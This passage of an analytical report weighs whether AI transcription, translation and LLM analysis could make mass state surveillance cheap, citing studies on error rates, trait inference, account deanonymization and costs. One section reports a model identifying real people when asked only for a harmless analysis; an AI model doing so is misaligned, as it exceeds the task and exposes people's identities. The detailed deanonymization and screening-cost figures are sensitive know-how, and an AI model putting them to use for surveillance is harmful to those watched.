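Speech recognition software can also transcribe words that nobody said. Koenecke and colleagues (2024) found in *Careless Whisper* that about one per cent of their Whisper transcripts contained invented phrases or sentences. Nearly 40 per cent of these inventions were harmful, for example because they added violence. Inventions were more common when speakers paused for longer. An agency that used such software to look for threats could flag people for words they never said.

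Whisper is now an old system, and few researchers have repeated the measurement on newer ones. Khaled and colleagues come closest, with a count of "runaway" transcripts, which had more than 50 words and over five times as many words as the speaker had said. Whisper produced 131 in 53,597 clips, or about one in 400, and EchoNova's recogniser produced none. EchoNova's software includes a guard that stops it repeating a phrase over and over.

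Other recent systems still get stuck in such loops. Before scoring, the researchers cut any phrase that a system had repeated more than ten times in a row. This lowered the error rate of Google's Gemini 3.5 Transcribe from about 20 to 16 per cent. When a commercial service returned a runaway transcript, they also sent the clip again, up to three times. An agency could do the same.

Invented text is easiest to catch when it makes the transcript too long for the recording. A short, plausible sentence that nobody said is more dangerous, but the word error rate counts it as a few inserted words, the same as a few stray "ums".

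According to GDELT Project's *AI's Pivot To Fluency & Existential Non-Determinism Vs FBIS/BBCM*, newer machine translation systems favour smooth English over faithfulness and can change the meaning each time they run, "from 'grain' to 'gas' to 'weapons'". The post gives no figure for how often this happens. It contrasts these systems with the American and British services that translated foreign broadcasts for their governments, where the difference between "no" and "never" could be the whole point of a statement. Running a translation several times and comparing the results would expose these changes, but not an error that the system makes every time. According to Machine Translate's *WMT26*, the 2026 machine translation conference included a test set for systems that refuse to translate, add text or make it up.

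### Languages with little data

Public evidence is thinnest for the languages that agencies found hardest to staff. At WMT in 2025, the best system translating English into Bhojpuri, which some 50 million people in India speak, scored 94.9 and beat the human translation. The best system translating into Maasai, a language of Kenya, scored 9.8. The organisers called the Maasai output largely unusable, and systems often wrote Swahili instead. However, the human translation scored only 9.6 and the annotators hardly agreed with one another, so the low scores may reflect the raters as much as the systems.

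The International Workshop on Spoken Language Translation (IWSLT) runs a yearly contest in translating speech from languages such as Levantine Arabic. In 2024 every team's main entry for Levantine Arabic into English first transcribed the speech and then translated the text, and the teams struggled mostly with the transcription, according to *Findings of the IWSLT 2024 Evaluation Campaign* (2024). The winner, which finished more than eight BLEU points ahead, had trained its speech recogniser on a private collection of Levantine speech and used a much larger language model.

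By 2025 the single-model approach worked for many of the contest's languages. *GMU Systems for the IWSLT 2025 Low-Resource Speech Translation Shared Task* (2025) describes how a team at George Mason University adapted one existing speech model to ten language pairs, including Tunisian Arabic, Bemba and Irish into English. The adapted model did well on all of them except Quechua into Spanish, which had too little training data. For languages that were not in the model's original training data, the team got much better results by first training it to transcribe them.

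The 2026 IWSLT tests included Hausa, Igbo, Yoruba, Bemba and Central Kurdish. The organisers supplied 180 hours of translated Bemba speech, 30 hours of Kurdish and 26 hours of Bhojpuri. These are very small amounts to learn a language from. By the FBI's planning standard, one linguist could listen to the Kurdish collection in less than two weeks.

The list included neither Uyghur nor Tibetan, though both matter a great deal for surveillance in China, where state-backed institutes are developing models for minority languages. Commercial translation systems also cover them poorly. Cohere's 2026 model supports 50 languages, including Persian, Urdu and Punjabi, but not Uyghur, Tibetan, Pashto or Hausa.

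Dialects of a major language can be nearly as neglected. *Rosetta at AlexandriaX-2026* (2026) reports that one team's translations in the AlexandriaX contest scored 33 for Jordanian Arabic and 12 for Mauritanian, on a scale like BLEU's. A state that wanted to cover a particular dialect could pay for the missing data. EchoNova employs more than 100 people to transcribe Arabic speech for training. An agency could have its linguists do the same for a few months, after which the software might cover far more calls than they could. The shortage of linguists would then limit how soon a state could build such a system, but would have much less effect on how many calls it could process afterwards.

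### The case against relying on machines

Some of the evidence in the Foreign Policy Research Institute's article against replacing military linguists with AI is old. The machine translation it calls "fatally flawed" dates from the Bosnian War of the 1990s. The Phraselator, a handheld device that played recorded phrases and put off Nepali speakers in trials, dates from the early years of the Iraq war.

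The article gives other figures without dating them or naming the systems tested. It cites a study in which speech recognisers did 2 to 12 percentage points worse on non-American accents, and reports that recognition of Mandarin tones fell from about 95 per cent in isolation to 80 per cent in continuous speech. It also credits MIT Technology Review with the finding that the best models failed to maintain context in 34 per cent of multilingual translations, but does not explain what counted as a failure.

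Two of its claims about text do not fit the 2025 WMT results. The first is that machine translation needs as many as three corrections per sentence. WMT's annotators found the most errors in Icelandic, about five per passage. The English test passages averaged about seven sentences, so even Icelandic had less than one error per sentence, and that average includes weak systems. The second claim is that AI struggles with Korean because its word order differs from that of English. Human raters could not reliably separate the two best English-to-Korean systems from a professional translator.

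The article's claims about speech are better supported. In the 2026 tests, the gap between standard and Lebanese Arabic is about 17 percentage points for the best systems, wider than the accent gap the article cites. The article is also right that software has trouble with what a speaker means beyond the words. In a 2026 contest on preserving a speaker's intent in speech translation, the best system scored 1.2 points below human performance on a five-point scale (Ward, de Korte and colleagues, 2026, *The Interspeech 2026 Challenge on Transfer of Pragmatic Intent in Speech-to-Speech Translation*).

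The article also cites Israel, whose military intelligence has built its own Arabic language model. The head of the intelligence corps' language school said in 2025 that the war in Gaza had shown "how wrong it was to believe that technology can replace human beings". The school's head had a stake in training linguists, but also knew the army's tools better than most outside critics.

Much of the institute's argument is about soldiers who deal with people face to face. The institute describes an Israeli interrogator who believed a suspect because of a hand gesture, and it worries that a machine will not win anybody's trust. Neither concern applies to a wiretap, where the linguist cannot see the caller and does not want to be noticed.

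### Finding a call and proving what it says

Many of these errors are compatible with the prediction that AI will expand surveillance, because an agency needs less accuracy to find a call worth listening to than to prove what someone said in it. The NSA already used rough transcripts to find such calls.

If a recogniser gets each word of Lebanese Arabic wrong 23 per cent of the time, and its errors are independent, it would transcribe a ten-word sentence perfectly only 7 per cent of the time (0.77¹⁰). But if the callers say an important word three times, it would catch the word at least once 99 per cent of the time (1 − 0.23³). Even at the 43 per cent error rate for the very poor audio in the Arabic contest, it would catch the word 92 per cent of the time.

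Real errors are not independent, so the second result is too optimistic. A recogniser that was not trained on the name of a village is likely to get it wrong in the same way every time. Recognisers are also least accurate on names and unusual words, which are often what the analyst is looking for.

An experiment with Tunisian speech supports the same conclusion. Sullivan and colleagues had contestants build systems to identify the purpose of a recorded request from a fixed set, and the best system was right 76 per cent of the time. In a companion test, the systems had to extract the details of each request. The best one had an error rate of 94 per cent, although the rules counted a detail as wrong if a single character was off. The software could often tell what a request was about but got its details wrong, even though the recordings were clear.

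The first ability may be enough for sorting calls. If a linguist listens before anyone acts, a wrong detail wastes some of the linguist's time. But if an officer acts on the machine's English alone, the same mistake can put the wrong person under suspicion. When the software wrongly ranks a call as unimportant, nobody will listen to it and catch the mistake.

### Secret recordings and speakers who hide their meaning

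No public test uses the recordings that agencies collect, so systems could perform better or worse on them than in the tests. Agencies have archives of real calls, linguists who can transcribe them and the money to train their own systems. The IWSLT winner of 2024 gained a large lead by using this kind of private data. But agencies' recordings are messier than those in the contests, and a recogniser that does well on familiar material can fail on new sources, as the dialect identifier did.

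The people whose speech and writing were used in the contests also had no reason to disguise what they meant. WMT's slang requests concern expressions such as "tbh", which young English speakers know. But if two people agree that "the wedding" means a delivery, that usage won't appear in any training data. Even a perfect translation of "the match begins tomorrow" would not have shown the NSA what the message referred to.

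A linguist who has listened to the same family for months learns its nicknames and notices when somebody sounds odd. An LLM could read the same months of transcripts in a few minutes, and it might notice that people discussing a match never otherwise talk about football. The contests do not measure whether it would do so reliably when a fifth of the words are wrong and the speakers know that a machine may be listening.

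## Tests of automated sorting, profiling and identification

An agency that has translated a million messages still has to find the few that matter. Software can label each message, for instance as a threat or as harmless, find the messages that answer an analyst's question, or summarise what one person has said over a month. It can also infer facts about an unknown writer, such as age or home town, and work out which accounts belong to the same person. Researchers have tested LLMs on all these tasks, though mostly on public text and mostly in English.

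These tests usually measure precision and recall. Precision is the share of the software's answers that are right, and recall is the share of the right answers that the software finds. If a thousand messages contain threats and a program flags one of them and nothing else, its precision is 100 percent and its recall is 0.1 percent. An agency can usually raise precision by acting only on the answers that the software rates most likely to be right, but then it misses more of the right answers.

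### Inferring traits from ordinary posts

*Beyond Memorization* (Staab, Vero and colleagues, 2023) tested whether LLMs could infer personal traits from clues in online comments, such as a complaint about waiting for a "hook turn", a manoeuvre drivers make mainly in Melbourne. The researchers spent about 112 hours reading 520 profiles from the forum site Reddit and recording what each revealed about eight traits, including age, income and location. Then they gave the comments to nine models. GPT-4 did best, matching the researchers' answers 85.5 per cent of the time on its first guess. It was strongest on sex (97.8 per cent) and weakest on income (62.5 per cent). The researchers estimated that the models cost a hundredth as much as human labellers and worked 240 times as fast. After a commercial tool had removed place names and other identifying words, GPT-4 still got the location right about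 55 per cent of the time, down from 86.

The researchers did not know the users, so these scores measure agreement with a careful human reader, including that reader's mistakes. They also drew the profiles from forums where people tend to talk about themselves. But software does not have to outperform a careful reader to be useful to an agency that wants a cheaper analyst.

Later systems use LLM agents, which can plan several steps and collect material on their own. *Automated Profile Inference with Language Model Agents* (Du, Li and colleagues, 2025) tested a system of four agents on 220 Twitter users. Between 82 and 91 per cent of the inferred traits were right, depending on the model and the kind of user. With GPT-4, a profile cost $0.59 and took about 30 seconds, compared with roughly an hour for a person. The researchers checked academics' traits against their web pages, but for public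 figures they asked another copy of GPT-4, which is a weaker check. In a separate test on synthetic users, they replaced a tenth of each user's comments with other people's, and accuracy fell only slightly, which suggests that such a system could still work on an account that several people share.

An agency may also start with a name, such as one heard in an intercepted call. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Profiling for Pennies*, gave an agent little more than a person's name and affiliation. It used public web pages to build a profile with over 90 per cent factual accuracy, in less than ten minutes and for under $3. People who leave few traces online would be harder to profile, and Du and colleagues acknowledge this limit in their own system.

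### Linking accounts to one person

People who post under pseudonyms have been protected by the hours of work it took to identify them. *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs* (Lermen, Swanson and colleagues, 2026) tested whether an agent could do that work. The researchers chose 338 users of Hacker News, a forum popular with programmers, who had linked to their LinkedIn profiles. They summarised each user's posts, removed names and links, and gave the summaries to an agent with web access. The agent correctly identified 67 per cent of the users, and nine in ten of the names it gave were right. Each attempt cost between $1 and $4.

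A larger test worked in the opposite direction, starting with 987 known LinkedIn profiles and searching for the matching accounts among 89,000 on Hacker News. At 99 per cent precision, the LLM system matched 45.1 per cent of the profiles. An older statistical method, adapted from an attack that matched anonymous Netflix ratings to public film reviews, matched 0.1 per cent.

People who wrote more were much easier to match. In a test on film discussions, the researchers split each Reddit user's comments into two profiles and tried to match them. At 90 per cent precision, they matched 3.1 per cent of users who had mentioned one film in both profiles and 48.1 per cent of those who had mentioned ten or more.

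Agents can also link records without being told to. Ko, Jeong and colleagues (2026), in *From Weak Cues to Real Identities*, found that the model Claude 4.5 identified the right person in 16 of 20 cases when asked only for a harmless analysis of the data. An analyst who requests a summary might therefore get a name as well. In another test, an agent identified ten people from 40 search histories that the internet company AOL had released without names in 2006. The researchers had picked these histories because the searches in each repeatedly concerned the same places, jobs or interests.

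Models identify a much smaller share of people when the material was not chosen for its clues. In *AgentDoxx*, Wen and Li (2026) had a model write 822 interviews based on real people who had publicised themselves on Reddit, so the correct identities were known. The best models identified just under half. When Wen and Li tried to identify the people in 1,250 real interviews that the AI company Anthropic had released without names, they could verify only 43 matches. A similar attack on the same interviews, in *LLM Anonymization Against Agentic Re-Identification* (2026), produced 53.

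| Material | How the researchers chose it | Share identified | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| 338 forum users | Had linked to their own LinkedIn pages | 67% | Lermen and colleagues |
| 822 synthetic interviews | Based on people with public web pages | 47–48% (best models) | Wen and Li |
| 40 search histories | Repeated the same places, jobs or interests | 25% | Ko and colleagues |
| 1,250 real interviews | Whole collection | 3.4% | Wen and Li |
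| 1,250 real interviews | Whole collection | 4.2% | *LLM Anonymization Against Agentic Re-Identification* |

The figures in the last two rows are probably too low, because the researchers counted only the matches they could confirm. Still, they are a better guide than the first row to what an agency could expect from unsorted anonymous text.

Lermen and colleagues also estimated that even if only one in 10,000 people in a search had a second account to find, a simpler version of their system would identify about 9 per cent of the people who did, at 90 per cent precision. Most people with a second account would go unidentified, but the results might still satisfy an agency that wanted to find whatever critics it could and did not need to find them all.

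A state would also need to know how far to trust the software's confidence. For six of the strongest set-ups that Wen and Li tested, only 18 to 45 per cent of all the names offered were right, but 89 to 97 per cent of those marked high or very high confidence were. The labels' reliability varied between models. Names that Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro marked "High" were right only 44 per cent of the time, so an officer who acted on that label would pursue the wrong person more often than not. The five best set-ups included two open-weight models, Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3 Flash, which a state could run itself.

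These experiments used mostly English text, and none tried to match a person's posts in one language to their posts in another. Lermen and colleagues relied mainly on what people said about themselves, such as their jobs, places and interests, and a translation should keep most of that. Writing style can also help identify an author, but translation probably destroys much of it. IARPA funds research on recognising authors across different kinds of text, including the work in *Cross-Genre Authorship Attribution via LLM-Based Retrieve-and-Rerank* (2025).

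### Searching foreign material in English

The tests closest to an analyst's daily work come from MATERIAL, the IARPA programme on searching foreign speech and text with English queries. *Beyond Ranked Lists* (Agarwal, Barry and colleagues, 2025) describes one team's system and the results of the programme's third phase, which covered Farsi, Kazakh and Georgian. Most queries were words or phrases. If a query combined "brother" and "auction", a document counted as relevant only if it contained equivalents of both. Other queries were for a concept. For example, a query about safaris should find hunting expeditions in East Africa but not a cruise on the Nile.

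A single translation is a poor basis for this kind of search. The program has to choose one English word for each foreign one, and the analyst may have typed a synonym. The team therefore combined several translation programs with other evidence to estimate how likely each English word was to match each sentence. The programme scored the results for every query with this formula:

score = 1 − (M + 40 × F)

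M is the share of relevant documents that the system missed, and F is the share of irrelevant documents that it wrongly returned. The best scores ranged from 0.83 to 0.85 on text and from 0.72 to 0.80 on speech. A system could score 0.80 by missing a fifth of the relevant documents and returning no irrelevant ones, or by finding every relevant document and wrongly returning 0.5 per cent of the others. In a collection of a million calls, the second system would return about 5,000 irrelevant calls for every query.

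The lower scores on speech are a bigger problem than the formula shows, because speech results take longer to check. *Cross-language Information Retrieval* (2021), a survey of the field, points out that people can skim a page of results faster than a set of recordings.

MATERIAL's systems found documents for people to read. TREC, the yearly evaluation of search systems run by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, also tests software that writes an answer from the documents it finds. *Overview of the TREC 2025 RAGTIME Track* (Lawrie, MacAvaney and colleagues, 2026) describes a test in which systems had to search four million news articles in Arabic, Chinese, English and Russian and write a short report in English, citing a source for each statement. The best system covered about 23 per cent of the facts that the human judges expected. For the system with the most reliable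 sourcing, the cited articles fully supported 64 per cent of sentences. Coverage was low partly because reports were limited to 2,000 characters, and longer reports covered more.

An automatic judge gave one of the leading systems 50 per cent for coverage, while people gave it 23. Automatic judging was also unreliable in *ArabicDialectSafety* (2026), where a model judged whether other models' answers to harmful prompts in Arabic dialects were safe and agreed with a human on only 77.7 per cent of them. An agency that used one model to check another's sorting could easily think the sorting was better than it was.

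### Sorting a translation instead of the original

An agency whose software works best in English can translate everything into English first and sort the translations. Whether this reduces accuracy depends on the classification task.

*SWARM* (2026) tested models on recognising web pages that supported Russian propaganda. Using the original text instead of an English translation changed the models' F1 score, which combines precision and recall on a scale from 0 to 1, by at most 0.02. Fluent speakers checked 78 of the translations and found that 14 per cent had lost some nuance and none had seriously distorted the meaning.

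*Translate, then Detect* (2025) compares ways of spotting abusive comments in 16 languages. In 13 of them, translating the comments into English before classifying them worked better than using a classifier trained on a different kind of text. The gain was larger for languages with better translation and more data, so it was smallest for the kind of language that agencies had most trouble staffing.

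Accuracy falls further when a judgement depends on a detail or an allusion. In *Evaluating the Robustness of Fact-Checking LLMs on Multilingual Evidence* (2026), a Llama model checked 80 per cent of claims correctly in English but only 18 per cent in Romanian. Translating the Romanian into English raised that to 51 per cent. Hateful memes often depend on a cultural reference, and *From Native Memes to Global Moderation* (2026) reports that translating their text made detection worse for every model tested.

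All of this was written text. Intercepted speech would bring recognition errors as well, and these classification tests leave them out.

### Dialects and ambiguous messages

Sorting software may also treat some groups worse than others. *MIRAGE* (2026) measures how often four models associate Muslims with violence when they complete a text. The rate was 11 to 17 percentage points higher for Egyptian Arabic than for English, and 9 to 15 points higher for Levantine Arabic. The study did not ask the models to sort messages, so it does not show that they would flag an innocent Egyptian's messages as threatening, but it gives an agency reason to test for that before relying on them. If the bias did carry over to sorting, Levantine speakers would be disadvantaged twice, because speech recognisers also do worse on their dialects.

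Some messages have no agreed label. *What Majority Labels Hide* (2026) covers 6,731 YouTube comments in Saudi, Egyptian and Moroccan Arabic. Three native speakers of the relevant dialect labelled each comment as sexist or not, and the researchers kept all three labels because people disagreed. The paper cites earlier work in which LLMs did well on comments that people agreed on but worse on disputed ones, which the models tended to label offensive. A system with the same tendency would send a linguist many jokes and insults, and if nobody checked, it would put their writers under suspicion.

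### What summaries lose

Summaries save the most reading but also hide the most errors, because the reader sees only what the model kept. *SAUCE* (Sung, Kandula and colleagues, 2026), a study by researchers at the American research company RTX BBN Technologies, came close to the conditions of a wiretap. It used real telephone conversations in Arabic, Spanish, Mandarin and Russian, many of them between friends or relatives. GPT-4o wrote three 200-word English summaries of each call, one from a human translation, one from a machine translation of a human transcript, and one from a fully automatic transcript and translation.

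The researchers measured coverage, the share of a call's most important facts that appeared in the summary, and faithfulness, the share of the summary's facts that the call supported. With the fully automatic version, coverage fell by nearly half, but faithfulness stayed above 90 per cent. When the input was poor, GPT-4o wrote general statements that were true but left out the particulars.

In the summary of the human translation of one Spanish family call, Carlos had driven the speaker to a visit and received no help there. In the machine-translated version, Carlos did not get much attention, and in the fully automatic version, he showed a lack of interest. Another relative, Ernesto, had bought a car, but this became a plan to buy one. An analyst trying to establish who had a car that week would get the wrong answer from a fluent summary.

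The faithfulness figure is also probably too high. The researchers used a separate program to decide whether a call supported each fact, and they tested it on an older set of English phone calls. At the setting they chose, and searching the whole call, the program accepted about 60 per cent of the statements that people had labelled unsupported. Some of those labels were doubtful, but many of the program's errors came from confusing speakers or tenses. These errors matter because investigators often need to know whether a person did something or only talked about doing it.

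Newer speech recognisers would probably reduce the loss, since the study used a version of Whisper. Results also varied by model. Working from human translations, the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 covered more of each call than GPT-4o but added more that nobody had said. In *AraHalluEval* (2025), people checked Arabic summaries by 12 models against the original articles, and the most common errors were contradicting the article and making things up. There is little other evidence across languages. *A Large-Scale Multi-Dimensional Empirical Study of LLMs for Conversation Summarization* (2026), one of the broadest tests of the task, covers only English.

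### Test sets and real traffic

Most of these tests used data that were known to contain something to find. The TREC judges kept only topics for which they had already found at least ten useful articles, and in most of the account-linking tests every person had a matching account. Relevant messages are far rarer in real traffic, so if a system had the same error rates there, a much larger share of the messages it flagged would be false alarms.

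The people in the tests were also easy to identify. Lermen and colleagues note that users who link to their own LinkedIn pages may never have cared much about anonymity. A dissident who expects surveillance will say less and may plant false details. But a state has information that the researchers lacked. It can ask a phone company who owns a number and where the phone has been, so it does not need an LLM to infer the owner's home town. Inference from text is most useful where a state has no such records, as with anonymous accounts on foreign platforms.

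The tests provide the least evidence about how well software detects intent. Researchers can check whether a comment is sexist, whether a page repeats propaganda or whether a user lives in Melbourne, at least by asking several people. But they have no collection of private messages for which they know whether the writers later did what they seemed to be planning. An agency knows a little about this from the cases it investigated. It seldom learns the truth about people the software didn't flag, so it can estimate the software's precision but may have no idea of its recall.

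## What reading everything would cost, and how many false alarms would follow

An agency might accept software that makes many mistakes if it is cheap enough to run on calls that nobody would otherwise hear. AI companies charge for language models by the token, a word or part of one, with separate prices for input and output. An hour of English speech at 150 words a minute comes to 9,000 words, or roughly 12,000 tokens.

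### The FBI's unheard hours at 2026 prices

The FBI left 1.2 million hours of audio unreviewed between 2003 and 2008. Complete transcripts would contain about 14 billion tokens, which a model could read for about $14,000 at $1 per million tokens. In September OpenAI began selling a cheaper model, GPT-6 Luna, at $0.10 per million tokens of input and $0.50 per million of output, as Franzen (2026) reported in *OpenAI releases GPT-6 Sol and Luna models*. At that price, reading the transcripts would cost about $1,400, and writing a full English translation would add $7,200.

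Turning the recordings into text costs far more. In August 2026 OpenAI charged $0.0045 a minute for transcription, or 27 cents an hour, so transcribing the backlog would cost $324,000. Models that accept audio directly are cheaper. For customers who can wait for results, Google Cloud charged $0.15 per million input tokens and $1.25 per million output tokens for Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite. Google counted each second of audio as 25 tokens in an earlier generation of its models. If it counts audio the same way for Flash-Lite, the model could translate the whole backlog into English for about $34,000.

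Listening to every recording once, at normal speed, would take 800 years of work by linguists working 1,500 hours a year, or 1,200 years at the FBI's planning standard of 1,000 hours. If a linguist costs $100,000 a year, the lower figure comes to $80 million, about 240 times the cost of transcribing, reading and translating everything with OpenAI's models. The $100,000 is a guess, but linguists would still cost far more than the models if it were doubled or halved.

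Models split text in some scripts into many more tokens than English text, but this adds little to the total cost because reading is a small part of it. If a language needed five times as many tokens, the cost of reading would rise to $7,200 and the total would rise by less than 2 per cent.

An agency would probably run a model on its own computers rather than send its intercepts to a company, so list prices are only a rough guide to what it would pay. Still, more than one company seems to offer such prices. TechNode (2026) reported that the Chinese company DeepSeek charges 1 yuan per million tokens of input and 4 yuan per million of output for its V4.1 Flash model outside peak hours. At seven yuan to the dollar, that is about 14 and 57 cents, close to the price of Luna.

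### Listening to a whole country

A government that wanted to listen to everyone would have much more audio to process than the FBI did. In a country of 10 million, if each person talks on the phone for 10 minutes a day, one day of calls contains about 1.7 million hours of speech, or 20 billion tokens, which is more than the FBI left unheard in six years.

| Task | Cost per hour of speech | The FBI's 1.2 million hours | One day of the country's calls |
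|---|---|---|---|
| Transcription (OpenAI) | $0.27 | $324,000 | $450,000 |
| Reading the transcripts (GPT-6 Luna) | $0.0012 | $1,440 | $2,000 |
| Writing a full English translation (GPT-6 Luna) | $0.006 | $7,200 | $10,000 |
| Total for these three steps | $0.28 | $333,000 | $462,000 |
| Direct translation from audio (Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite) | $0.03 | $34,000 | $47,500 |

Over a year, the three-step route would cost about $169 million, or $17 for each inhabitant, and the direct route about $17 million. Asking for a short note on each hour of speech instead of a full translation would halve the cost of the direct route. Written messages are cheaper still because they need no transcription. If everyone in the country also wrote 500 words a day, Luna could read it all for about $700.

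Human listeners would need about 608 million hours a year to hear the same calls, which is full-time work for more than 400,000 people, or one for every 25 inhabitants. At the Stasi's ratio of one employee to 180 people, the country would have about 56,000 employees for all kinds of work, not just listening. The labour limit that Schneier describes has nearly disappeared for this part of the work.

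These sums leave out interception, storage and the engineers who keep the system running. At these prices, an agency would also have to accept the error rates measured in the tests. A stronger model would make fewer mistakes, but OpenAI charges $8 per million input tokens for GPT-6.2 Astra, 80 times as much as for Luna. Having Astra read every transcript would cost $160,000 a day. A sensible agency would therefore use a cheap model on everything and an expensive one only on the transcripts the cheap model flagged.

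### How long the prices will keep falling

Roodman and Bye (2026), of the research group Epoch AI, estimated in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* that the cost of reaching a given test score has fallen 13-fold a year. The fall is fastest just after a model first reaches the score, at about 75-fold a year, and slows to 4.7-fold a year two years later. *The Price of Progress* (2025), an MIT study, estimates a slower fall of five- to tenfold a year for the same level of performance, and reports that the newest models have become more expensive to run.

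If the price of the direct route fell at Epoch AI's average rate, processing a day of the country's calls would cost about $3,700 a year from now, or about $10,000 at the slower rate. Neither rate is a safe guide to speech, because Epoch AI used tests of mathematics, science and games, and transcription is the most expensive step in the three-step route. Newer models are also not always cheaper. Google charged $0.075 per million tokens of audio input at the standard rate for its old Gemini 2.0 Flash Lite, and it charges four times as much for Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite. The newer model is presumably better, so the price of a given quality may still have fallen, but an agency that always wants the latest model may not see its bill shrink.

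Nils Lehr objected in a comment on Roodman and Bye's article that investors' money lets AI companies sell at a loss, so prices exaggerate how much cheaper the technology has become. But even if true costs were ten times the list prices, the direct route would cost about $170 million a year, or $17 a person, which many governments could afford.

### Ten million people and a thousand targets

Reading everyone's calls cheaply helps only if the software can pick out the right people. Suppose that 1,000 of a country's 10 million inhabitants are plotting an attack, and that the software flags 99 per cent of them and 1 per cent of everybody else. It flags 990 plotters and 99,990 other people, so fewer than one in a hundred of the people it flags is a plotter.

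The general formula is

share of flagged people who are targets = cT / (cT + f(P − T))

where P is the population, T is the number of targets, c is the share of targets that the software catches and f is the false-positive rate, the share of other people it wrongly flags. Because T is so small compared with P, the false-positive rate decides almost everything. Software that caught only half of the targets would still flag 100,490 people instead of 100,980.

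An analyst has to check each flagged person. Suppose it takes ten hours to listen to a selection of the person's calls, compare them with other records and write up a decision, and that an analyst works 1,500 hours a year.

| False-positive rate | People wrongly flagged | Targets caught | Share of flagged people who are targets | Analyst-years to check everyone flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 999,900 | 990 | 0.1% | 6,673 |
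| 1% | 99,990 | 990 | 1% | 673 |
| 0.1% | 9,999 | 990 | 9% | 73 |
| 0.01% | 1,000 | 990 | 50% | 13 |

A false-alarm rate of 1 per cent is an optimistic assumption. Nobody has published the rate at which an LLM mistakes innocent callers for people planning violence, and in the tests on easier questions, GPT-4 got a Reddit user's location wrong about one time in seven.

The false-alarm rate also needs a stated period. If the software screened everybody afresh each day with a 1 per cent false-alarm rate, and its mistakes were independent, it would flag 97 per cent of innocent people at least once in a year (1 − 0.99³⁶⁵). In practice the mistakes would be far from independent, and the software would flag the same people repeatedly, perhaps because they joke about bombs, speak a dialect that it handles badly or share a name with a suspect.

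### A second machine

One remedy is to have a better model read everything the flagged people said. At five hours of speech each over a month, the 100,980 people on the list would produce about 505,000 hours. Transcribing that would cost about $136,000 and having GPT-6.2 Astra read it about $48,000, which is cheap compared with paying 673 analysts.

If the second model also caught 99 per cent of targets and wrongly kept 1 per cent of the others, and its mistakes were independent of the first model's, the list would shrink to 980 targets and 1,000 innocent people. Thirteen analysts could check it in a year. But two models that read the same garbled transcript are likely to make the same mistakes. If the second model cleared only half of the innocent people, about 50,000 would remain, and checking them in a year would take 340 analysts.

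Bruce Schneier wrote on his site, Schneier on Security, in 2023 that AI tools make mistakes but people do too, and that agencies can copy the tools by the million. Copying a tool lets an agency monitor more calls, but it doesn't correct the tool's mistakes. Four hundred thousand listeners would make different mistakes, and a supervisor might notice that one of them kept misunderstanding a phrase, whereas copies of one model would tend to misunderstand that phrase on every line in the country. An agency would do better to add a second model from a different maker, or to give the second model information that the first lacked, such as where the callers' phones had been.

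### Checking becomes the slow stage

The strongest practical objection to the prediction of mass spying is that software only moves the bottleneck to checking and acting. Another reader of Roodman and Bye's article, who signs as Mira, made a similar point about AI in general. Mira argued that the price of finished work includes retries, verification and the person who signs off, and expects that price to fall much more slowly than the price of running the model.

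Police already have this problem with material that software helped to find. American technology companies report suspected images of child abuse to an American clearing house, which passes reports concerning Germany to the German Federal Criminal Police Office, the BKA. In 2024 the BKA received 205,728 of them, and 106,353 concerned something criminal under German law, according to a joint statement by the interior ministry, the BKA and the government's commissioner on child abuse (BMI, BKA and UBSKM 2025). Staff search the reports for leads. About half of the reports were relevant, a better rate than all but the last row of the table, but the BKA's officers were still overwhelmed, according to heise online's *Sexual abuse*. They passed cases to state police forces about 16,000 times. The software was not necessarily wrong about all the irrelevant reports, since some may have concerned images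 that are illegal in America but legal in Germany.

The European Union automatically screens air passengers' booking data against police databases and sets of suspicious characteristics. EDRi's *Mass surveillance of external travellers may go on, says EU’s highest court* reports that, by the European Commission's own assessment, five out of six people flagged were wrongly identified. EDRi, a network of European digital rights groups, took this as proof that the method was unsuitable. The court accepted the screening on condition that people review the matches. For one in six people flagged in the invented country to be a real target, the false-positive rate would have to be about 0.05 per cent.

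Before that ruling, the Advocate General, who advises the court, had argued that review works only if the reviewer can understand why the system flagged somebody, and EDRi pointed out that self-learning systems cannot guarantee this. An LLM can quote the sentences it relied on, which would make a check much shorter. But a reviewer who doesn't speak the language cannot tell whether the quotation means what the English translation suggests.

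So the translator bottleneck returns at the checking stage. Suppose the country's language is Pashto and the agency has eight people who know it, as the FBI did in April 2004. Those eight could check 1,200 people a year and would need 84 years to finish the list.

### States that do not need to check

The agency does not have to check everyone on the list, however. If the eight linguists checked 1,200 people a year picked at random from the list, they would find about 12 targets a year. If they picked from the whole population instead, they would find one every eight years. The list would therefore help them find about a hundred times as many targets, even though 99 per cent of the people on it are not targets, and they would find still more if software ranked the names by likelihood. The comparison slightly overstates the software's advantage, because police without such a list would follow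 up tips and known associates rather than pick people at random.

A state can also skip the check and punish people on suspicion. Schneier on Security's *AI Surveillance and Social Progress* (2026) describes systems that would work like speed cameras for any rule, notifying people of a violation and fining them immediately. Fines, cancelled passports and blocked accounts take almost no staff time, so a state can impose them on 100,000 people about as easily as on 1,000. Imprisoning one inhabitant in a hundred, however, would take more prison cells per person than almost any country has.

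Even if 100 innocent people were punished for every guilty one, people would still have an incentive to obey. In the example, a person who obeys has a 1 per cent chance of punishment, compared with 99 per cent for a person who doesn't.

The arithmetic also changes with what the state is looking for, because people who complain about the government are much more common than people planning attacks. If half a million of the 10 million inhabitants complained, the same software would flag 495,000 critics and 95,000 others, and 84 per cent of the list would be correct. The low base rate is a good argument against using mass screening to find terrorists, but a much weaker one against using it to find dissent, where the state's difficulty would be having too many real targets to deal with.

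Not checking the list would harm the state too. The software would wrongly flag loyal officials, soldiers and their families, whose resentment matters more to a ruler than most people's. Officers who cancelled passports straight from the list would never learn how often the software was wrong, and would be unlikely to notice if it got worse.

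## Misuse reports from AI companies

Some security officials and contractors already use commercial chatbots for surveillance work through ordinary accounts, and the companies that run the chatbots can read what they type. When a company finds that an account has broken its usage policy, it bans the user and sometimes describes publicly what the user did. Agencies disclose so little about their own tools that these misuse reports are among the most detailed public evidence of how states use language models to watch people.

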